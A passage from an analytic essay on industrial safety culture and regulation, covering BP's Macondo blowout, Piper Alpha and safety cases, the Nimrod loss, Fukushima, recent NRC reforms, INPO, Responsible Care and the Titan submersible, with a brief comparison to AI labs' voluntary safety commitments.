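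People again took a low injury rate as a sign of safety. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Transocean later called 2010 its best year for safety by its own measures and paid its executives bonuses accordingly. After an outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The Baker Panel had explained this mistake to BP in detail three years before the blowout, which suggests that an investigation does not automatically change how a large company judges danger, let alone how its contractors do.

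The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had conflicting duties. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and also policed their safety. Stricter safety rules could slow drilling and so reduce the government's income. Former directors told the National Commission that questions about payments had taken up most of their time. The agency did not require the pressure test that the crew misread, and had no rule on how to carry one out. The conflict seems to have affected what the agency's leaders focused on and which expertise they funded. Nobody produced an order to treat BP leniently to protect revenue. Within weeks of the blowout the government began to divide the agency, and eventually gave leasing, safety and the collection of payments to three separate bodies.

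Competitive pressure describes the 737 MAX better than it describes BP's accidents, for which production pressure is the more accurate term. The cuts at Texas City came from head office's spending targets, and the hurry at Macondo came from the daily cost of the rig. Investors may have wanted BP to match the returns of other oil companies, but no customer was threatening to leave BP, as American Airlines had threatened to leave Boeing.

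### Companies under the same pressure

The inquiries into Boeing and BP have the usual weakness of covering only companies that had accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites a related warning from the engineer Nancy Leveson that investigators who explain an accident as a chain of events tend to pick out technical faults and operators' errors and miss wider causes. Investigators looking for commercial pressure can make the opposite mistake, since nearly every business decision affects costs. An email about cost found after an accident is therefore only weak evidence, unless such emails are rarer at safer companies.

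Airbus is a rough comparison. It faced the same contest as Boeing and also chose new engines over a new design, but had no comparable crashes with the A320neo. Competition alone was therefore not enough to cause the 737 MAX accidents. Boeing differed from Airbus in the 737's older design, the promise to Southwest, and perhaps its culture. Many current and former employees told the House committee that finance had displaced engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but most described this change after the crashes.

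The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, though only Texas City had an explosion on that scale. A poor safety culture can evidently last for years without a disaster, which the panel would have missed if it had visited only Texas City.

After the Gulf blowout, the heads of other large oil companies told Congress that they would not have drilled the Macondo well as BP did. They had an obvious interest in saying so. The National Commission was not persuaded that the problem was confined to BP, and pointed out that Transocean and Halliburton worked for oil companies all over the world.

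## How regulation shapes safety culture

The FAA left most of the checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, and the Minerals Management Service collected revenue from the drilling it regulated. Both cases fit the fourth premise of the common argument, that outside rules and inspectors do not offset the pressure to cut costs. But two failures are too few to judge how regulators usually perform. Better evidence comes from industries that changed their rules after a disaster and from inspections of randomly chosen workplaces.

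### Five kinds of regime

Governments regulate dangerous work in at least five ways, and staff can draw good or bad lessons from each.

| Regime | What the company must do | What staff learn at best | What they learn at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive regulation | Use the equipment and procedures that the rules list | Some precautions are never optional | Safety means passing the inspection |
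| Safety case | Argue in writing that its plant is acceptably safe, and persuade a regulator | How their own plant could fail | How to write a persuasive document |
| Required management system | Write, follow and audit its own safety procedures | Managing risk is the company's job | Every problem needs another form |
| Liability | Pay for the harm it causes | An accident would cost more than preventing it | Never put a known danger in writing |
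| Oversight of culture | Show that leaders and staff put safety first | Anyone may question a decision | Which answers please the assessor |

Prescriptive rules are easy to check, and they suit hazards that regulators already understand. But a company can obey every rule and still miss a hazard that none of them covers. In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens counted nine groups of statutes on workplace safety and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. The committee thought so much law had led people to see safety as a matter of rules imposed from outside. In 1974 Parliament began replacing many of the detailed rules with a general duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable.

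After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, governments agreed on an international code that requires shipping companies to run a safety management system and name someone ashore with direct access to top management. Such requirements can go wrong. Størkersen and colleagues found that companies respond by writing far more rules than anyone asked for.

### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

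Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the North Sea, about 120 miles (190 km) north-east of Aberdeen. It had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that readily turns into flammable gas. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a relief valve from one pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. They had not refitted the valve by the evening, when the other pump stopped. The night shift had seen the paperwork for the first pump but not the separate paperwork for its valve, so they started that pump. The public inquiry thought it most likely that condensate then leaked past the plate. The condensate exploded at about 10pm.

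The blast broke through walls designed to resist fire but not explosions. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers from the water intakes. About 20 minutes later, a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform burst in the heat. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, many from smoke in the living quarters. Two rescuers also died.

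Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, published his report in November 1990. He found that Occidental's permit system, which was meant to keep each shift informed of the others' work, had been failing for some time. A worker had died on the platform the year before the disaster in an accident that exposed similar weaknesses. Managers had assumed the system worked because they heard no complaints. A Department of Energy inspector visited the month before the disaster and missed the problem. Cullen considered such visits too superficial to test how a company managed safety. The department was also responsible for encouraging oil production.

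Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, which had no stake in oil production. Regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every platform. The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and describe how it will manage them. No platform may operate until HSE has accepted its safety case. Cullen wanted operators to do this analysis mainly to satisfy themselves that the platform was safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

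Some of the most useful changes were prescriptive. A 1989 regulation required emergency shut-off valves on the pipelines that reach platforms. Pipelines like these had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Such measures may account for some of the later improvements credited to safety cases.

British waters had no comparable platform disaster in the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there had been one in the previous 21 years of production, and at that rate the chance of none in 35 years would be about 19%. Gas and oil leaks are common enough to be more informative. The number that HSE classed as major or significant fell by roughly half over the 2000s, to 61 in the year to March 2009, but rose to 85 the following year. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE also inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which had accepted safety cases, and found neglected maintenance and plant in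 poor condition on many of them.

The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked in American waters, where the rules were mostly prescriptive. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so corporate culture alone probably does not explain the difference. But Europe and America also differ in many ways besides their rules, and these death rates mostly reflect personal safety. Britain's change of regime after the Piper Alpha disaster probably helped, but nobody has separated the effect of the safety case documents from the effects of a new regulator, new valves and the memory of the 167 deaths.

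### When a safety case is only paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment containing a pipe carrying very hot air. The Ministry of Defence had approved a safety case for the aircraft that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently written.

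Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The safety case rated the hazard that destroyed the aircraft as improbable. An outside adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without checking it properly. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had distracted its staff from airworthiness.

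The engineer Nancy Leveson objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways it could fail. Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth keeping, but wanted them shorter, written by the people who run the system, and renamed "risk cases".

The ministry was the Nimrod's owner, operator and regulator, so nobody outside it could reject the safety case. British offshore oil companies have to persuade HSE to accept theirs. The Nimrod's loss is therefore strong evidence against safety cases that nobody independent reads, and weaker evidence against offshore ones. But an independent regulator can also be deceived by a long document if it lacks the engineers to challenge it.

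### Regulating culture directly

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, which suggests that production pressure can affect a regulator as well as the company it oversees.

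The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) covers reactor owners, their suppliers and other users of nuclear material. It defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals", and lists traits such as a questioning attitude. The agency had traced earlier incidents to weak safety culture, with causes that included perceived production pressure. In one of these incidents, security guards at a plant were sleeping in a "ready room" during their shifts.

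The NRC cannot enforce the statement. An NRC (2011) brochure says the agency did not develop the traits for use in inspections. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the agency for announcing that a good culture was "swell" without requiring one.

INSAG's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) accepts that regulators cannot regulate culture directly. Surveys would not help, because staff have a reason to answer favourably when a licence depends on the result. NRC inspectors instead trace the faults they find at a reactor to broader weaknesses, and watch for the same weaknesses in later findings. Their judgement of the culture therefore rests on actual events, but they may notice a problem only after equipment has begun to fail.

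### Inspections at random

Companies with bad safety records attract more inspections, so simply comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones can make inspections look harmful. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by studying workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's workplace safety agency chose at random for inspection. It compares 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

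Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival. With 409 pairs, they could have missed a small loss of jobs, but a large one is unlikely. Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied random inspections across the United States and found about 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

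Some evidence is less favourable. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) estimated that inspections leading to a penalty reduced injuries by 19% in the early 1980s but by only 1% between 1992 and 1998. The inspections were not randomly assigned, so the randomised studies deserve more weight. Still, the benefit may depend on the period and on how an agency carries out inspections.

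Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to companies that inspectors did not visit. From 2009 OSHA issued a press release whenever it imposed a penalty above a threshold, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces near firms with penalties just above the threshold to workplaces near firms with penalties just below it. The two groups of firms had committed similarly serious offences, but only the first group got press releases. Other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km of a firm just above the threshold then had 73% fewer violations than those near a firm just below it, and fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests that employers worried mostly about how their own workers would react.

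These studies are the best evidence against the fourth premise, because ordinary inspectors made workplaces measurably safer with no detectable cost to firms. However, the studies cover injuries and rule-breaking, not process safety.

### Fukushima and capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission to investigate, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

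Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Soviet inspectorate had belonged to the ministry in charge of the RBMK's design. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. The agency neither wrote a rule about this risk nor made TEPCO act. In 2006 the agency also asked utilities to reassess their plants' earthquake resistance. TEPCO quietly put off its final report until 2016, and the agency let the delay continue.

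TEPCO feared that new safety requirements would interrupt operation and help opponents who were suing to close its plants. In October 2012 a company task force admitted much of this, saying that TEPCO could have prepared better but had worried about lawsuits and shutdowns. The admission went against the company's interest, which makes it stronger evidence than the findings of investigators, who can be accused of hindsight. It also shows how liability can discourage precautions, because managers have a reason not to make an improvement that will look in court like a confession that the plant was unsafe.

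The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, started an argument by writing in the English edition that the disaster's causes lay in Japanese habits such as deference to authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis replied that blaming a national culture let the people responsible avoid accountability. The commission's own findings support Curtis. They describe a regulator with a conflict of interest, too little expertise and a tendency to rely on the utilities, none of which is peculiar to Japan.

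### The case against heavier regulation

Stricter rules can raise costs without improving safety, and they can lead staff to believe that compliance is enough. INSAG warns that staff will take shortcuts around procedures they see no use for, and may then do the same with vital ones. It still considers a culture of following rules a prerequisite for the more committed culture it hopes for.

American nuclear licensing offers a test of what stricter scrutiny achieved. Each reactor needed a permit to build and a licence to operate. Reviews became much longer after about 1970, partly because a 1971 court ruling required the government to assess each plant's environmental effects itself. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) compared how long the reviews of 115 reactors took with the number of safety events their owners reported between 1984 and 2020. The comparison allowed for each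 reactor's age and size, its builders' experience and the politics of its state.

Reactors whose operating licences took twice as long to review had about a quarter fewer reported events. The average review lengthened from 21 months before the court ruling to 82 months for applications made after it, and this increase was associated with 42% fewer events. A longer review of the construction permit made no detectable difference to the number of events. The number of documents that state governments filed in the proceedings also made no detectable difference, although it was associated with delays of about 9%.

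Benson suggests that the operating review dealt with how each plant would run, whereas reviewers of construction permits often saw unfinished designs. If so, some delays in the United States improved safety and others did little or nothing for it. The study cannot prove cause and effect. Reviews also took longer because utilities ran short of money, and few of the reported events were serious. Delay also harms safety, since a coal plant that runs in place of a delayed reactor kills people through air pollution.

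### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) explains that the order also gave the agency 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 to decide whether an existing one could keep running. The NRC also had to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. According to the order, the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. At the signing, the head of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul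 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces limits on the fees it can recover if it misses its licensing deadlines. This puts the regulator itself under production pressure, though supporters of the deadlines would argue that it was under too little pressure before.

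Some of the changes move from prescriptive rules towards something like a safety case. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants may propose their own measures of risk and must show by calculation that their design meets them. The rules no longer use the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" for radiation doses, though general dose limits still apply. The success of this approach will depend on whether the NRC has people who can find mistakes in an applicant's calculations.

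The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a report by Congress's auditors cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the reforms. Most officials and outsiders whom the auditors consulted were not worried about safety, and the NRC approved one small reactor four months early. But Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He also warned that the agency was meeting its deadlines while handling roughly one application at a time and would struggle when several arrived together, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

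Inspections of existing plants are the most disputed change. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) reported in March that NRC officials had proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Hours would fall by 56% for emergency preparedness and 30% for reactor safety, but each plant would keep its permanent inspectors. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that the programmes were mature and turned up few problems. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant findings that the plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. By May the Commission had revised the inspection programme, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, put the savings in oversight at about $9m and 40 posts.

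Groom's argument has the same weakness as a manager's belief that a quiet year proves a precaution unnecessary. Few inspection findings do not show that plants would stay safe with fewer inspections, because operators may be keeping them safe in expectation of inspections. Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs* quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists making this objection when NRC staff proposed smaller cuts during Trump's first term. The randomised studies give him some support, though they cover workplaces with far less oversight than a reactor. An agency could test the effect by cutting inspection hours at a randomly chosen half of its plants and comparing the results.

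Critics also fear for the NRC's independence because the White House budget office can now review its safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator, and cited Fukushima as a warning. The NRC's commissioners still decide on licences, and no published case shows the White House ordering them to approve an unsafe reactor, so the comparison with Japan is about what could happen.

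By late 2026 several changes were final and the largest was not:

- In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Opponents feared that this would bypass civilian oversight. The agency replied that its reviews would stay independent and added wording to say that safety standards had not changed, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports.
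- On 3 November it published stricter timetables for hearings in which people challenge a licence, for cases announced from 3 December. It dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- On 17 November it narrowed the work of its committee of outside safety experts, which would no longer review licence renewals as a matter of course. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives 1 February 2027 as the starting date, unless significant objections arrived by 17 December.
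- The main overhaul, a 553-page proposal of 1 July covering everything from siting to emergency planning, was due for a final decision around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

It is too early to judge the effect on safety. The 95 reactors have recently reported about 380 safety events a year, or about one per reactor every three months. A 15% rise from one year to the next would probably be distinguishable from chance. A fall would be harder to interpret, because plants with fewer inspectors might leave more events unreported.

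### When rules strengthen a culture

A rule changes a company's priorities when breaking it costs more than obeying it and someone is likely to notice the violation. Hausman's explanation for the good record of reactors in competitive markets depends on a strict regulator, but at Davis-Besse the NRC hesitated to order a shutdown. Staff who want to delay a job for safety reasons also have a stronger argument if they can tell their manager that the regulator will stop it anyway.

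A regulator's budget, its minister and its officials' careers must not depend on the industry's output, because the regulator may have to order a shutdown. Cullen's reforms met this condition by moving offshore safety to HSE, and Japan created a new nuclear regulator outside the industry ministry in September 2012. Independence achieves little without expertise, particularly under safety cases, where inspectors must judge whether an operator's argument is sound. A country with few experts may do better with prescriptive rules for well-understood hazards, even if they are cruder.

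Staff also need to understand what a rule is for. Haddon-Cave and INSAG both wanted the people who do the work to help write the documents that govern it. Regulators could help by removing requirements after checking that they no longer prevent anything. Benson's results suggest looking first at how American regulators reviewed construction permits, and then at how they reviewed operating licences.

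Regulators need to be more careful with publicity, because it can discourage people from reporting problems. Johnson's results support publishing violations, but British Airways received far more reports after promising not to punish the crews who filed them. A regulator can get both benefits by publicising what its own inspectors find and protecting what staff report voluntarily. Event reports from American reactors fall between these two categories, since owners must file them and anyone can read them.

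## When an industry polices itself

Regulators often lack the expertise to challenge the companies they oversee, so it can make sense for companies to check each other. Under self-regulation, an industry sets standards and enforces them on its own members. The members know the equipment well, but they also have to pay for the precautions they require, so they may prefer to require few. American nuclear power, the chemical industry and deep-sea submersible operators have all relied on self-regulation, with very different results.

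### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's inspectors

At about 4am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody died.

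Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake but corrected it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the accident told the industry to set safety standards for itself and check that plants met them. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), under a retired admiral from the nuclear navy.

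INPO sends each plant teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They watch people work for a couple of weeks, give the plant a rating and write a confidential report. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, think INPO is effective partly because it deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, according to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which wanted a similar body for offshore oil. The industry's mutual insurer reportedly takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

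Competing companies accept this because they all fear another accident, according to *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The book describes the system as surprisingly successful. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for months and imposed expensive new requirements on every plant, including well-run ones. Owners also share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act. If there are 100 similar reactors, 99% of the risk to the owner of one comes from the others, so each owner has a good reason to pay for inspectors to visit the other plants.

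INPO cannot close a reactor. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

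American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year, and by the early 2000s most went a whole year without doing so. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits regulators and the protesters who taught themselves enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Rees relied on more than a hundred interviews, which are better evidence of how the system works than of how many accidents it prevented. INPO also failed to stop the corrosion that nearly breached the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, although it had been inspecting plants for two decades.

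Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking the ratings. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse to release INPO reports it had received in confidence. People living near a plant therefore have to trust that the NRC will act on what INPO tells it.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas over the city and killed thousands of people. The plant had been losing money and had cut staff. Its managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of use. Union Carbide said that a worker had put the water in deliberately, but sabotage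 would not explain why the refrigeration and flare were out of use.

Bhopal damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust. The threat of legislation may also have prompted the programme. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), the association drew it up while Congress was debating a law on chemical accidents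 with much the same content.

Responsible Care has ten principles and originally had six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects including process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies should manage but not what results they should achieve. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

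King and Lenox compared members with non-members to test whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each substance by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

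Members were already dirtier than similar firms, and they did not improve faster. Before 1990, members and non-members cut emissions at about the same rate. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two. The gap remained when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own average. On their other measure, emissions relative to similar plants, members improved significantly more slowly in the basic analysis, but the difference was not significant in the within-firm comparison. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so that comparison was based on little data. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and less confident that it slowed them down.

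The comparison could be unfair to the programme. Members were supposed to audit their suppliers and customers, so they may have helped non-members improve. They may also have reported their early emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

Later economists who compared plants also found no reduction in air pollution from membership, and in several versions of their analysis members' pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants. But economists who studied nearly 3,000 American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. The size of that effect is uncertain because firms chose whether to join, so the economists had to estimate how members would have behaved outside the programme.

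These results can both be right. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, so a manager who learns at an association meeting how to prevent one has a reason to use the advice. Emissions mostly harm other people, so the manager has less reason to follow advice on reducing them. Self-regulation may therefore be better at sharing knowledge than at making firms act against their own interests.

### The Titan submersible

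On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that operated it. The Titan had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends, an unusual design for such depths. Submersible owners normally have the design and construction checked by a classification society, a private body that sets standards for ships and inspects them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) credits such practices with helping to give commercial submersibles a strong safety record. OceanGate had one of its earlier submersibles classed, but not the Titan.

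In early 2018, five years before the implosion, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practices. Some of them belonged to the Marine Technology Society's submersibles committee, but the society decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter. Rush received a copy anyway and called the committee's chairman to say he was leaving the society. The chairman replied that Rush could not leave because he had never paid to join. The society had no membership to revoke, and Rush did not need its approval to dive.

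Warnings from inside the company also failed. In January 2018 the director of marine operations raised safety concerns about the first hull, and Rush fired him. The director complained to OSHA, and OceanGate sued him. He eventually withdrew the complaint, partly because it was making no progress. In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and a colleague then found a large crack in the hull. Rush fired the director of engineering and told customers that a problem with the support ship had delayed the expedition. The second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers towards a wreck at about 3,800 metres.

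OceanGate was also running out of money. Rush lent the company $1.85m between June 2022 and May 2023, and the company asked employees to go without pay for a time. After the 2022 season it left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter. The storage yard quoted $1,750 for a protective cover and reportedly got no reply. In 2023 the company hired a cheaper ship that had to tow the submersible, which made it nearly impossible to inspect the hull at sea. After a loud bang during a dive in July 2022, sensors had recorded a change in the hull, but OceanGate did not analyse the data properly.

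A shortage of money explains this later cost-cutting better than it explains the decision to avoid classification, because Rush had long argued that classification societies hindered innovation. He also piloted the Titan himself, so he presumably did not expect it to fail. Fear of dying might help stop a safety culture from decaying, but it cannot restrain someone who is convinced there is no danger.

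Classification was voluntary, but the Coast Guard had authority over the Titan. Federal rules require an inspection certificate for any submersible that carries even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists", dived in international waters and never registered the Titan anywhere. It considered registering in the Bahamas but dropped the idea after learning that the authorities there required classification. The Coast Guard concluded that the Titan was still subject to American law. It also concluded that the government missed an opportunity to intervene in 2018, when OSHA did not investigate promptly.

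American rules also gave operators little reason to cooperate. Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet (46 metres), about one-eightieth of the depth of the Titanic. Industry leaders told investigators that this limit might encourage operators to avoid certification. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) found both the voluntary guidance and the American regulations insufficient. The agency asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study of the industry and base new rules on its findings, Good Morning America reports. It also wanted the international guidelines for submersibles to become mandatory, according to gCaptain.

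### What makes self-regulation work

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals, 1990–96 | Deep-sea submersibles, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes, and shared accident costs | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection | INPO teams visit every plant | Companies assess themselves | A classification society, if the owner asks for one |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment, insurance costs, a report to the NRC | Gentle pressure | None against an operator that ignores its peers |
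| Members | Every operator | About one firm in ten | Operators who choose to take part |
| The state | Can close a plant, and has done so | Enforces its own laws, not the codes | Had legal powers but did not use them in time |

A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to police itself, but this is evidently not enough, since all three industries had one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs a firm $1m a year and protects an industry-wide reputation worth $10m a year. In an industry of five equal firms, each gains $2m from its own precaution and will take it. With 1,500 equal firms, each gains less than $7,000 and will leave it to others. Even there, a single firm with a fifth of the business would gain $2m and act alone. This fits King and Lenox's finding that large, well-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

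The other firms need a penalty, and they need inspections to know whom to penalise. Without them, a careless firm can join to improve its image (adverse selection), and a member can relax once it has joined (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding. King and Lenox conclude that the inspectors should be well-informed outsiders. INPO's teams are only partly outsiders, since they work for the industry, but a visiting engineer has little reason to cover up faults at another company's plant.

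Cheating is easier to notice in a scheme with few members, which is mildly encouraging for AI labs, whose safety commitments are largely voluntary. But a single reckless operator can cause a disaster, and reckless operators are the least likely to join. The state therefore needs power over companies outside the scheme, and someone has to tell it when to act. INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-policing body, reported failing plants to an agency that could close them. Warnings about the Titan submersible went to Stockton Rush, the head of the company that operated it, who ignored them, and to OSHA, which did not act in time.

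Three cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, because nuclear power had all of them and the other two industries lacked several. The chemical association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Comparing members' accident records before and after that change, with non-members as a control, would help separate the effect of inspection from those of the other conditions.

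### When standards keep out rivals

Established companies can write safety standards that hurt their competitors more than they protect the public. In 1971 an executive at the leading American maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler code had the force of law in most states. He helped draft a question about a rival's device and contributed to the society's reply, which implied that the device was unsafe. His company's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

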